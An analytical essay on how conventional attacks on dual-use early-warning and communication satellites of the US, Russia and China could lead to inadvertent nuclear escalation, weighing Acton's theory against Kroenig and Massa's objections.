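# Attacks on Dual-Use Warning and Communication Satellites and the Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War

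## What the satellites do in nuclear warning and command

China, Russia and the United States each operate early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches from the infrared light of the rockets' exhaust. The United States also sends orders to its nuclear forces through communication satellites. Many of these satellites are also used in conventional war. A satellite that would detect a nuclear attack on Washington also detects short-range missiles fired at troops, and its data help to intercept those missiles. An enemy fighting with conventional weapons therefore has an ordinary military reason to disable it.

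If an attack disables a country's warning satellites during a conventional war, its leaders may conclude that the enemy wanted to get its conventional missiles past their defences. But they may also conclude that a nuclear strike is on its way and that the enemy has first removed the sensors that would have detected it. *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan 2024) notes that the US Department of Defense has voiced concern that China may attack or disrupt US early-warning satellites in a regional war, presumably one over Taiwan.

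Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of sensors, links, centres and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* lists its functions, drawing on the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, holding the leaders' conference, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. The system must always permit nuclear use that the president has authorised (positive control) and never permit any other nuclear use (negative control).

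A dual-use satellite supports both nuclear and conventional operations. Entanglement is the wider condition in which nuclear systems share assets with conventional ones or can be damaged by non-nuclear weapons. Russian and Chinese teams studying it for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, included missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that are based side by side, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear command systems. Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from conventional operations that were not intended or expected to cause it. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) examined one way this could happen, in which attacks on dual-use command systems during a conventional war would also degrade the target's nuclear command and control, even if the attacker did not intend this.

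Governments chose to use the same warning and communication systems for nuclear and conventional forces. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology and crisis decisions, attributes this choice to convenience, lower cost and flexibility. The systems once reserved for nuclear command were expensive, and conventional commanders wanted to use them too.

### One missile, minute by minute

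Suppose Russia fires one intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from a silo at a target in the United States. The flight takes about half an hour. The times that follow are approximate because they depend on the missile, its path and the position of the sensors.

In its first minute, the missile climbs through the lower atmosphere, where water vapour absorbs much of the infrared light coming up from the ground. Once the missile is above the vapour, its exhaust stands out sharply against a dim background. In the older US satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the exhaust's light entered through a sunshade and a corrector lens, passed the detector array, and struck a mirror that focused it back onto the array. A ground station uses the signal to work out where and when the missile was launched and its rough heading.

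The missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes. After that the warhead coasts, and this type of infrared satellite has no plume to detect. Crews on the ground must quickly decide whether the signal is a missile and, if so, whom it threatens.

Ground radars detect the attack after the satellites do, because a missile must climb above a radar's horizon before the radar can detect it. When the United States first planned warning satellites, it expected them to give 20 to 33 minutes' notice of impact, compared with 10 to 25 minutes from its northern radars. On a half-hour flight, radar confirmation would therefore arrive between minute 5 and minute 20. Unlike infrared sensors, radar can track the objects as they coast, and those tracks are used to calculate the point of impact.

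Commanders then assess whether North America is under attack, and if they think it may be, they bring the president and senior advisers into a conference. US land-based missiles can reportedly leave their silos within about five minutes of a presidential decision. Because the warhead lands at about minute 30, an order to launch them before impact must come by about minute 25. After the wait for radar, that leaves between five and twenty minutes for the assessment, the conference and the decision with both satellite and radar evidence available.

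A submarine-launched missile leaves less time because the submarine can fire from much nearer. A flight of 2,000 or 3,000 kilometres may take ten to fifteen minutes, and a missile on a flatter path arrives sooner and stays below the radar horizon for longer. In such a case, the minutes a satellite adds may make up most of the warning time.

### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and ground radars. It guards against false alarms because a physical effect that misleads one sensor may not affect the other. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector but returns no radar echo, and an orbiting object can look like a warhead to a radar but has no plume. Podvig (1994) described the Soviet system's satellites and radars as two layers meant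 to provide reliable warning without false alarms. The Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so it could not follow the principle strictly and relied more on its satellites.

Without the satellites, warning comes later and from radar alone. Officials trained to expect two confirmations must then either act on a single source or wait for a second confirmation, perhaps the first detonations.

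How much early warning matters depends on what a state plans to do with it. Launch on warning, which US officials usually call "launch under attack", means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. A government that relies on this option needs every minute of warning, far more than one that plans to absorb the strike and then retaliate. According to Defence24's *Launch on warning*, early warning had no place in Chinese planning for decades, because China would respond only after an enemy strike and a few extra minutes would make no difference. China has since moved towards launch on warning and built sensors for it.

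Losing warning also differs from losing the means to send orders, although one campaign against satellites could cause both. Leaders who lost every warning satellite but kept their communications could still retaliate after warheads had landed, if they and some of their forces survived. If they kept the sensors but lost the links, they would know that an attack was coming but might be unable to order a response. The main danger of losing warning is uncertainty, while the danger of losing communications is paralysis, which leaders can begin to fear before any link has failed.

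### The United States

For decades the US warning system relied on the Defense Support Program (DSP), whose first satellite reached orbit in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon 2026) reports that the programme grew to 23 satellites and that the US Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. The satellites were originally meant to discourage a Soviet first strike by making sure that Washington would know of it. They were later also used in conventional war, when US forces used them in 1991 to detect the shorter-range missiles that Iraq launched during the Gulf War.

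Its successor is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). The United States launched six SBIRS satellites into geosynchronous orbit between 2011 and 2022. At that altitude, about 36,000 kilometres, a satellite circles at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays over one region, but it views the far north at a poor angle. Other satellites carry more infrared sensors in highly elliptical orbits and spend most of each orbit high above the Arctic.

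Replacements are close. RTX (2026), whose subsidiary Raytheon makes the sensors, announced in April that the first next-generation geosynchronous satellite was complete and that Raytheon had delivered the sensor for the second. The original plan called for three satellites in geosynchronous orbit and two polar satellites in highly elliptical orbit. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*, a trade article for contractors, the Space Force requested no money for the polar pair in fiscal 2027 because satellites in low and medium orbits would cover the pole, but the House Armed Services Committee authorised $415 million to keep the pair going.

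There is official evidence for the conventional role of these satellites. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 111-page instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. The command issued the instruction in 2011 and released a redacted version in 2018. It may have replaced the instruction since, and the list of sensors is certainly out of date, but Hayes considers the basic design as relevant now as it was then.

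Under that design, one control station at Buckley, in Colorado, processes the satellites' data and sends the results over two networks. Reports of strategic attack go to national leaders and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. Reports of shorter-range missiles go to regional commanders and other users, including allies and the missile defence system. Army-style mobile processing units in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could also take data directly from DSP satellites and feed it into Link 16, the data network that US and allied forces use in battle. An enemy who wanted to weaken missile defences around an airbase in Japan might therefore attack the same satellites as an enemy planning a nuclear strike.

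Ground radars have also taken on extra duties. In 2011 the radars at Clear in Alaska and Cape Cod in Massachusetts were primarily for warning of missile attack and secondarily for tracking objects in space. Upgraded radars at Thule in Greenland, Beale in California and Fylingdales in Britain had two missions of equal rank, to warn of attack and to supply tracks to missile defences. A radar in North Dakota had the role of helping to characterise an attack. US forces also have detectors for nuclear explosions in orbit, mainly aboard the GPS navigation satellites, which makes GPS part of NC3.

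The main US satellites for nuclear orders and leaders' conferences belong to the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) system. The United States launched six into geosynchronous orbit between 2010 and 2020 to succeed the older Milstar series. Separate payloads in highly elliptical orbits serve the far north. AEHF resists jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions. Conventional commanders also value the resistance to jamming, and the Space Force openly provides the system to both strategic and tactical users, including some allied forces. Orders can also travel by ground radio and through aircraft, so losing AEHF would leave fewer links but would not necessarily cut off the nuclear forces.

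### Russia

Russia's current warning satellite system is called EKS, or Kupol ("dome"). *Early warning*, a survey kept by the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, lists six launches since November 2015 and four satellites that may have been working in January 2026. The number working is uncertain because outsiders have to infer a satellite's health from its orbit and radio signals, and they have disagreed over this evidence. Four satellites are thought to be enough to watch the places from which an enemy might launch continuously, but reliable detection would probably require the planned ten.

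The satellites now in orbit, called Tundra, follow highly elliptical paths. Hendrickx's *EKS* describes a second group intended for geostationary orbit, for which no names or designations had emerged when he wrote. Tundra satellites transmit to a western centre near Kurilovo, in Kaluga oblast, and an eastern one near Komsomolsk-on-Amur, which send the processed data to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk.

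Russia's early-warning radar network is more extensive than its satellite network. *Early warning* lists operating radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus, although the condition of some is uncertain. The network also tracks objects in low orbit. The large Don-2N radar near Moscow contributes to early warning and directs the capital's missile defence, which has 68 short-range interceptors.

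It is less clear whether the Tundra satellites also have a conventional role. Raju and Wan find that all three states need space systems for both nuclear and non-nuclear missions, but their finding covers many kinds of satellite, and they note that the degree of integration varies by state. A detector that can spot an ICBM from orbit could probably spot some shorter-range missiles too, and Russian air defences would benefit from the data. A conventional role is therefore an inference from physics and military interest, without evidence as explicit as the Strategic Command instruction.

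### China

China's warning satellites are codenamed Huoyan ("fire eyes") and labelled as civilian test satellites for communication technology. Defence24, drawing on Pentagon reports and a 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that China had at least one in 2019 and at least three in 2022. Estimates now range from three to five. The satellites are positioned over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific, which implies geosynchronous orbits. Logan and Saunders also count at least seven large ground-based radars at six sites. Chinese reports put the radars' range at around 4,000 kilometres.

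With only three satellites, China's system has little redundancy. Defence24 judges that losing one could blind the whole network, and Chinese analysts themselves argue that confirming an attack with confidence requires more sensors. An outage that the United States would consider minor could therefore seem catastrophic to China's leaders.

Defence24 also states that the same radars "and other systems" serve missile defence and non-nuclear operations. This is plausible for the radars, since missile defence needs tracking data. The article gives no separate evidence for the satellites, so their conventional use remains an inference, as in the Russian case.

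China may also have a weaker habit of confirming attack warnings. Defence24 cites a 2018 review of hundreds of Chinese academic papers, which found that analysts worried much more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. It also reports that the main Chinese academic database contains no equivalent of the term "dual phenomenology". Academic papers are an imperfect guide to what Rocket Force officers do on duty, and the relevant rules are secret. Still, states with few sensors have the greatest need for a rule on what to do when only one sensor indicates an attack.

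### How US operators judge a report and handle an outage

The Strategic Command instruction gives the fullest public account of how a signal becomes a warning, a process Hayes describes in three steps. In detection, operators pick out an event such as a launch from background noise, which can include aurora, solar glare and known satellites. In discrimination, they use features such as location and heading to decide whether the event threatens US interests. In notification, they pass the result to command centres. Strategic Command accepted that it could adjust the rate of false reports at each step but never eliminate them.

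How much error the warning system tolerated depended on the user. Strategic warning had to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". For regional commanders, whose troops might have only minutes to take cover, Strategic Command followed a policy called "assured" warning, which put speed first and knowingly accepted more false reports. In peacetime, crews on the regional network had to perform two separate actions to release a missile report, as a guard against mistakes, but in a crisis or war a site commander could reduce this to one. The same satellites supplied both kinds of warning, and this safeguard on regional reports could be relaxed in the very conditions under which an enemy might attack them. Hayes argues that real information in a crisis arrives degraded, and that designing procedures on the assumption that it will be unambiguous is "likely often misleading if not delusional".

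Most alarms are dismissed at an early stage. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School showing that, as tension rose in the early 1980s, routine conferences about missile events more than doubled from the level of the late 1970s, and conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold. Only six events led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference. No comparable public figures exist for today. By one account that Hayes cites, a quiet shift at Buckley now handles six to twenty missiles, and a regional war can produce hundreds in a day.

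Operators also report on the state of the sensors. Strategic Command rated each type of sensor by the share of the threat area it covered: green for 75 per cent or more, yellow for 25 to 74.9 per cent, and red for anything less. The test for the regional network was stricter. An area was green only if two infrared satellites could observe all of it from different angles, which allows crews to fix a missile's position in three dimensions. Losing one satellite could therefore lower a region's rating even while the other still detected launches there. A commander would know how much coverage had worsened before any missile was launched.

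Crews had to report an outage, its cause and the expected time of repair whenever a change in the regional network's status lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than two minutes. For strategic warning, Strategic Command planned for the loss of both main processing stations at once. Backup crews would then follow prearranged rules on which reports to release, how to classify missiles and how fast to report by voice, though censors removed the details of these rules. Crews would read out their reports in set formats if there was a failure in the data lines or in the computers at Cheyenne Mountain, the underground warning centre in Colorado.

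These procedures are suited to equipment that sometimes breaks. Two burst water pipes caused serious outages at Strategic Command's headquarters in the winter of 2010–11, and ageing fans there caught fire about once a month until 2010. Under the instruction's definitions, a "missile event" requires a warning from one of the networks, so a satellite that stops transmitting does not count as one and does not by itself start the sequence that ends with the president.

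In wartime, the pressing question is what caused the outage. The instruction made the head of Strategic Command responsible for assessing whether someone had attacked US spacecraft. That assessment can establish that an enemy disabled a satellite, but Hayes describes no procedure for deciding what the enemy wanted to achieve.

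## The theory: how a conventional attack on satellites could lead to nuclear use

A commander who knows that an enemy has disabled a satellite still has to guess why. *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), by Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an influential study of where such guesses can lead. Posen argued that nuclear war can grow out of ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air, as well as from an accident or a leader's preference for it, because conventional operations can unintentionally put pressure on the enemy's nuclear forces. He had already urged the leaders of both superpowers to recognise these pressures and guard against them in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), an article on NATO's northern flank.

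Submarine warfare illustrates the problem. A navy has sound conventional reasons to sink the enemy's attack submarines, which threaten its ships. But as Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) explain in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, the enemy may be unable to tell whether the navy is hunting those submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles. If it assumes the worst, it will wrongly believe that its nuclear deterrent is under attack.

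In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, extended the argument to command and warning systems that are in orbit or far from any likely battlefield, which analysts had mostly overlooked. He also raised the possibility that Chinese or Russian strikes might push the United States towards nuclear use. Analysts had scarcely considered this since the end of the Cold War, though they had warned for a decade or so that US strikes might have the same effect on China or Russia.

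The chain of escalation starts with what Acton calls an "incidental attack", a deliberate strike on a dual-use system that weakens the enemy's nuclear operations only as a by-product. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), a summary for policymakers, he gives several reasons why such attacks are becoming more likely and more damaging. Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and precise conventional missiles have improved. Digital command systems are vulnerable to cyber interference, and spending cuts have left the United States with fewer backups. The United States also relies more on dual-use systems than it used to, and the conventional doctrines of all three powers appear to increasingly emphasize attacking them.

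Acton describes three pressures that could follow a conventional attack on satellites: crisis instability, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window. Crisis instability was already a familiar idea, and he added the other two.

### Crisis instability

Crisis instability is the pressure to use nuclear weapons first, out of fear that waiting could mean losing the weapons or control of them. In Acton's account, it arises mainly when the United States is the attacker and China or Russia is the victim.

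In a conventional war with Russia, the United States might destroy a Russian early-warning radar to protect American satellites, because such radars also track objects in orbit and could help Russia attack them. Russia's warning satellites could also become targets if the United States deployed conventional long-range boost-glide weapons, which rise on a rocket and then glide at high speed, largely invisible to early-warning radars. Acton pointed out in 2019 that warning satellites would probably be the best means of detecting the launch of these weapons. The United States would therefore have a reason to attack the satellites, even though they may never have played any part in conventional war.

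Russian leaders then see that part of their warning network has stopped working. Russian and Chinese leaders have long feared a US nuclear first strike, and they increasingly fear a conventional one too. According to Acton and colleagues, these fears are worse because the leaders worry that a threat of nuclear retaliation for a conventional first strike might not be credible, and that US missile defences might intercept any missiles that survived. An attack on warning sensors would be a logical first step in either kind of strike.

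Whether the United States could disarm Russia or China matters less than whether they believe it could. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton stresses that fear of a disarming strike can create crisis instability whether or not the fear is well founded. US plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war could therefore be dangerous even if they had no chance of working.

Russia's first moves would probably be defensive. It might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert, or threaten nuclear use to make the United States stop. If it had lost its warning satellites, Acton and colleagues think it might begin the launch sequence for its ICBMs, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its ground radars detected an incoming strike or if the United States destroyed those radars. Under such a plan, losing the radars as well as the satellites could be enough to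 trigger a launch, even if no one had detected a missile. In extreme circumstances, Russia might use a small number of nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into backing down.

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Almost all Chinese analysts trust this pledge, but foreign officials doubt that it would hold after a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. Even if the pledge held, China would probably respond to such an attack by dispersing its mobile missiles, and Washington might think China was preparing to fire them.

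The pressure to use nuclear weapons is greatest on a country that relies on launch on warning. Acton wrote in 2019 that if China adopted this posture, attacks on its warning sensors could make its leaders fear losing their nuclear forces unless they used them. He thought China was more likely to adopt it temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day, which would put it in force when it was most dangerous. He also expected the danger to fall if Russia or the United States relied less on launching under attack.

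Some Russian specialists share this concern. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2017, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov judged that the radio links to early-warning satellites were more vulnerable than the nuclear command system itself, and that disabling them could start an unintended nuclear war. But according to Acton and colleagues, neither Russia nor China generally regards inadvertent escalation as a serious risk.

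### Misinterpreted warning

The United States is in a different position because it does not currently expect China or Russia to be able to disarm it. This could change, especially if its links to its nuclear forces became vulnerable. Even without fearing a disarming strike, Washington might escalate because of what Acton calls misinterpreted warning. It could mistake an attack on its nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) that was meant to help win a conventional war for preparation for nuclear use.

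His main scenario is a war in Europe. Russia is firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets there, and US missile defences are intercepting too many of them. US early-warning satellites are alerting the defences, so Russian commanders attack the satellites to get more missiles through. They have no plan to use nuclear weapons.

Officials in Washington learn that satellites they rely on for warning of nuclear attack have stopped working. Data from those satellites also help the interceptors meant to protect the US homeland from a limited nuclear strike. The officials could therefore conclude that Russia wants to ensure that a few nuclear missiles will reach American soil. As Acton put it in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, to Americans "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

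In this case, Washington fears a limited nuclear strike. Few officials would believe that Russia could destroy every American submarine, so they would find it hard to believe that it had attacked the satellites to prepare for a disarming strike. But even against a country with a survivable arsenal, Russia could use a limited strike to shock its opponent into ending the war. Russia would have a motive to blind the satellites whether or not it planned such a strike.

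If a radar then reported an incoming missile, correctly or not, officials who already suspected a nuclear attack would have no infrared data to check the report against. Acton considers the risk serious because Russia and China would have strong incentives to strike the satellites, and even a limited strike could badly weaken US monitoring of nuclear attacks. China could have the same motive as Russia if US defences were stopping its regional missiles in the Pacific.

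A physical attack on a satellite is likely to be obvious to its owner, but a cyber operation may not be. Acton's 2020 article describes how this can cause false alarms. Code that an enemy planted only to collect intelligence may look like a weapon. Operators may blame an attack for a failure caused by bad design or ageing parts, particularly if they would otherwise be blamed. A state may also attribute a third party's intrusion to the country it is fighting. And if its leaders think they could not detect a sophisticated cyberattack, they may reasonably suspect one even when every system appears to be working.

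### The damage-limitation window

The United States could also feel pressure to act even if it understood Russia's or China's purpose correctly. US nuclear strategy aims to limit damage to the country in a nuclear war by attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, with nuclear or conventional weapons, and intercepting the missiles that survive. To have any chance of success, US forces would need early-warning satellites to alert missile defences and sensors to find mobile missiles, and many of these systems are dual-use.

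If China began to disable these satellites during a conventional war, Washington might accept that China had no present intention of using nuclear weapons. But if the war turned nuclear a week later, the United States would no longer be able to find or intercept Chinese missiles. Acton calls the pressure to act before losing that ability the damage-limitation window. The pressure could begin before China had attacked anything, if Washington expected an attack. Sincere assurances from Beijing would do little to relieve it, because they would not restore the satellites.

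Damage limitation would probably fail, however, and Acton himself thinks so. In a preface he added to the 2018 article after publication, he wrote that the United States could not deprive China or Russia of the ability to retaliate, now or in the foreseeable future. He has since argued in *Two Myths about Counterforce*, published in War on the Rocks, that their forces are survivable enough to make preemptive strikes pointless, and that the United States should stop targeting those forces.

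He answers that leaders might be reluctant to give up the option during a large war, partly because they might not understand how unlikely it was to work. This is possible, but of the three mechanisms, the damage-limitation window still assumes the most about a leader's psychology, because a president would have to take a very great risk to preserve an option that would do almost no good. The mechanism explains conventional strikes to protect the remaining sensors more convincingly than it explains nuclear use.

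### Threats and alerts before nuclear use

Acton thinks that disabling a satellite could lead directly to a nuclear launch, but that other responses, which would still escalate the war, are more likely.

The United States could respond with a conventional strike on the weapons that threaten its remaining satellites. These weapons may be deep inside Russia or China, in areas the United States had so far avoided attacking to keep the war limited. Moscow or Beijing would see the strike as expanding the war into territory where some of their nuclear forces may be based.

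Washington might also threaten to use nuclear weapons if attacks on its command systems continued, as official US policy already implied in 2018. The threat could work, but if the enemy ignored it, the United States would have to carry it out or back down publicly during a war. Acton notes that the United States might carry it out.

Alerts and dispersals are meant to make nuclear forces harder to destroy, which should reduce the pressure to use them quickly. But a country preparing to fire would take many of the same steps. Leaders who feared losing contact with their forces might also give lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons (predelegation). A commander with this authority could mistake a local communications failure for an attack, or use a weapon in circumstances the leaders had not approved. This danger grows with the number of officers who hold the authority.

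These responses can provoke one another. In one scenario, Russia blinds US satellites to help its conventional missiles, and the United States, fearing something worse, attacks anti-satellite weapons deep in Russia. Russian leaders see American missiles landing far behind the front and disperse their mobile ICBMs. With its satellites damaged, the United States has less information to judge what the dispersal means. Misinterpreted warning in Washington has then produced crisis instability in Moscow, although neither government wanted a nuclear war when the fighting began.

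Even in an inadvertent nuclear war, someone would have to deliberately order the first nuclear strike. "Inadvertent" describes how leaders came to face that decision. Acton thinks that if either side used nuclear weapons, it would more likely do so in a limited way, to frighten the enemy into stopping, than to try to disarm it.

### What a blinded satellite is evidence of

Misinterpreted warning is a mistake about probability. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, helps show how the mistake could arise. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

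In a hypothetical 10,000 conventional wars between nuclear powers, the enemy is planning a nuclear strike in 2 per cent, or 200. In 90 per cent of those, or 180, it blinds the victim's warning satellites first. In the other 9,800 wars the enemy has only conventional aims, but if the satellites are useful in conventional fighting, it may blind them in half of those wars, or 4,900. A leader whose satellites have gone dark is therefore in one of 5,080 wars, and only 180 of these, about 3.5 per cent, involve a planned nuclear strike.

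If the satellites served only nuclear warning, an attacker planning a conventional war would have little reason to attack them. Suppose it did so in 2 per cent of such wars, or 196. The leader whose satellites were attacked would then be in one of 376 wars. The attacker would be planning a nuclear strike in 180 of them, or about 48 per cent.

| How often a purely conventional attacker blinds the satellites | Wars with blinding, out of 10,000 | Wars with blinding and a planned nuclear strike | Chance of a planned nuclear strike after blinding |
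|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,080 | 180 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1,160 | 180 | 15.5% |
| 2% | 376 | 180 | 47.9% |

Dual use thus makes attacks on satellites far more common, but it makes each attack weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike. False alarms are 25 times as common with dual use (4,900 in the top row against 196 in the bottom one). Dual use would therefore lower the risk of nuclear use by mistake only if it reduced the chance that leaders respond to any one false alarm with nuclear weapons by a factor of more than 25.

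A high rate of conventional attacks on warning satellites could reassure US officials only if they knew about it. Suppose that Russia would blind the satellites in half of all conventional wars, but US officials, who think of them as nuclear warning systems, assume it would do so in only 2 per cent. After an attack, they will put the chance of a nuclear strike at 48 per cent when it is 3.5 per cent. Acton and colleagues similarly argue that leaders who consider inadvertent escalation unlikely are more inclined to interpret ambiguous wartime events in the worst way.

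The other two inputs are just as open to dispute. If a losing enemy seemed so desperate that leaders put the initial chance of a nuclear strike at 10 per cent instead of 2, blinding would raise it to about 17 per cent, even if conventional attackers also commonly had a reason to blind satellites. But an enemy planning a surprise nuclear strike might leave the satellites alone to avoid alerting the victim. If it blinded them only 45 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a conventional attacker would, a blinded satellite would be weak evidence against a nuclear strike.

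None of this applies to the damage-limitation window, which depends on lost capability and would exist even if leaders judged the enemy's intentions perfectly. Even a president who believed there was a 48 per cent chance of a nuclear strike would still have to ask whether firing first would make anything better.

### Whether "use it or lose it" makes sense

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa think that firing first would almost always make things worse. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, they complain that theorists of entanglement write about pressures and spirals without explaining why a leader would choose to launch. Posen, for instance, lists nuclear responses from a limited demonstration to a full exchange against nuclear forces, and Kroenig and Massa ask what a leader would gain from any of them.

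Some critics argue that most of the literature relies on the idea of "use it or lose it", that a state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons will prefer to fire them first. They call this a false dilemma. A leader could instead surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, or attack in space or cyberspace. The state could also send submarines to sea and move or hide its mobile missiles. A nuclear first strike would be the worst choice against an opponent with a survivable arsenal, because the opponent could absorb it and retaliate.

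They argue that a small nuclear strike would be no better. Limited strikes coerce an enemy by raising the prospect of larger ones, which a state about to lose its arsenal cannot credibly threaten. They also see a contradiction with the theory of deterrence. If secure retaliatory forces reliably prevent nuclear attack, it is odd to claim that fear for its own weapons would lead a country to attack an opponent that has such forces.

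This is a strong argument against the simplest version of crisis instability, and it applies to satellites as well as missiles. A Chinese government that had lost its warning satellites and feared for its silos would still gain nothing by firing at a country whose submarines could destroy it in return. But Acton's claims are more modest. He also expects most of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa list, including alerts, dispersals, veiled nuclear threats and attacks in space. They count these steps as ways to avoid a nuclear launch, which is compatible with his warning that the same steps can make one more likely later.

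Kroenig and Massa also accept that a state with a survivable force, such as Russia, can credibly threaten limited nuclear war. Their case against limited strikes therefore applies to weak nuclear powers, but much less to Russia and the United States, the two countries in Acton's main example.

Misinterpreted warning does not depend on "use it or lose it" pressure. In Acton's example, the United States knows its arsenal is secure but fears that a nuclear strike is already coming, and a president who believes deterrence has just failed will be less reassured by it. The objection still partly holds, because a president with submarines at sea could wait for the first detonation and still retaliate. Waiting is therefore the better choice unless striking first would greatly reduce the damage, and Acton doubts that it would. For nuclear use to follow, leaders would have to overestimate what a first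 strike could achieve or put too much trust in a limited one.

Kroenig and Massa respond to the suggestion that leaders may be reckless or irrational by saying that such leaders might launch for any reason, "including because it is Tuesday." But people are more likely to make mistakes of judgement when they are frightened, short of time and missing their main source of information, and an attack on warning satellites would create all of those conditions at once.

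Their argument about China is out of date. In 2021 they could cite its no-first-use pledge, its tight central control of warheads, and its lack of robust early warning as signs that it had not built its forces to fire quickly. China has since moved towards launch on warning, which gives its leaders more reason to worry about losing early warning.

### Objections that apply only to bombers and missiles

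Much of the rest of the brief is about weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The danger is that a country might mistake an incoming conventional missile or bomber for a nuclear one. Acton treats this separately, as "warhead ambiguity", in *Is It a Nuke?* (2020).

Kroenig and Massa argue that a country under conventional attack is unlikely to have time to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. A bomber that a radar detects 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, will arrive in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify the aircraft, inform its leaders, get a decision and launch its nuclear weapons. Many American aircraft are stealthy, so the defender may not detect them at all and would then have no warning to act on.

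Leaders responding to the loss of a satellite have no immediate deadline comparable to the six minutes. The attack on the satellite is over by the time they discuss it, and the blindness may last for days or longer. They have time to think, which should reduce the danger, but they also face every later event of the war with poorer information.

Kroenig and Massa also argue that dual-capable weapons can make nuclear war less likely by multiplying targets. China has many missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and an enemy that hoped to disarm it would have to find and destroy them all. Dual-use satellites instead reduce the number of targets, because one satellite does the work of at least two separate nuclear and conventional ones.

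Two of their arguments about stability do apply here. A country losing its command systems might decide to make peace, since weakness usually encourages countries to concede. And an enemy that takes the risk of escalation seriously might leave the satellites alone. *Just Like Yesterday*, a 2023 review of recent books on nuclear competition, similarly argues that in war generally, the fear of inadvertent escalation can restrain states that are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons.

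Fear of nuclear escalation restrains states from attacking dual-use systems only while they still feel it. Kroenig and Massa recommend that the United States continue to plan attacks on its adversaries' dual-use systems, including their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), without undue concern about nuclear escalation. They also argue that US nuclear threats to protect satellites may not be credible, so they would back them with threats of conventional retaliation and with measures to make attacks on the satellites fail. This advice lets the United States fight more effectively if their theory is right, but removes a reason for caution if it is wrong.

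### The historical record

Kroenig and Massa rely most on history. Dual-use systems are not new, and Péczeli and Bahney (2021) also note that nuclear and conventional systems existed side by side during the Cold War. In the 1950s, American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons flew reconnaissance missions over the Soviet Union, and Soviet fighters shot some of them down. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought nuclear-capable B-29s while US leaders were making nuclear threats. India used Mirage 2000 aircraft, which also have a nuclear role, against Pakistani forces in 1999, 2002 and 2019. None of these episodes led to nuclear use.

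The Cold War overflights, Korea, the Gulf War and the three Indian operations are evidence that leaders do not automatically assume the worst about a dual-capable aircraft. We can learn very little from them about warning satellites, because neither side blinded the other in any of these cases. Even for aircraft, the sample is small. If the six cases counted as independent trials, the absence of nuclear use in all of them would still be statistically compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a risk of nearly 40 per cent in each. No one believes the risk is that high, but the record alone cannot rule it out. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war against each other that could test the theory.

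Their closest case to an attack on NC3 is the Gulf War of 1991. The US-led coalition began the war by destroying Iraq's command system, perhaps more completely than any attacker had done in modern war. Iraq had chemical weapons and had threatened to use them. Saddam Hussein should have ordered a chemical attack before he lost the ability to, according to the logic of "use it or lose it", but he did not.

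Kroenig and Massa call the comparison imperfect and concede that no similar case involves a nuclear-armed state. Saddam's restraint is evidence against the idea that leaders escalate as soon as they start to lose control of their forces. But he had no warning satellites to lose, and chemical weapons could not have protected him from the nuclear retaliation his opponents had threatened.

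## What governments say they would do

Official doctrine is useful evidence of how leaders would interpret an attack on their satellites, because history offers few comparable cases. Its main weakness is that governments publish nuclear doctrine partly to frighten their opponents, so a declared threat may not predict what a president would do. Russian officials define nuclear deterrence as a set of measures that includes "information" measures as well as military ones, according to a translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute (2024) at the US Naval War College. Publishing the doctrine is presumably one of the information measures. Promises of restraint have a similar weakness, because a government can drop them once a war starts.

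Doctrine is better evidence of how officials classify attacks. If a government has publicly grouped its warning systems with its nuclear forces, its officials will probably start from that grouping when an enemy disables a warning satellite, and they may treat the attack as a nuclear matter before considering the enemy's intent.

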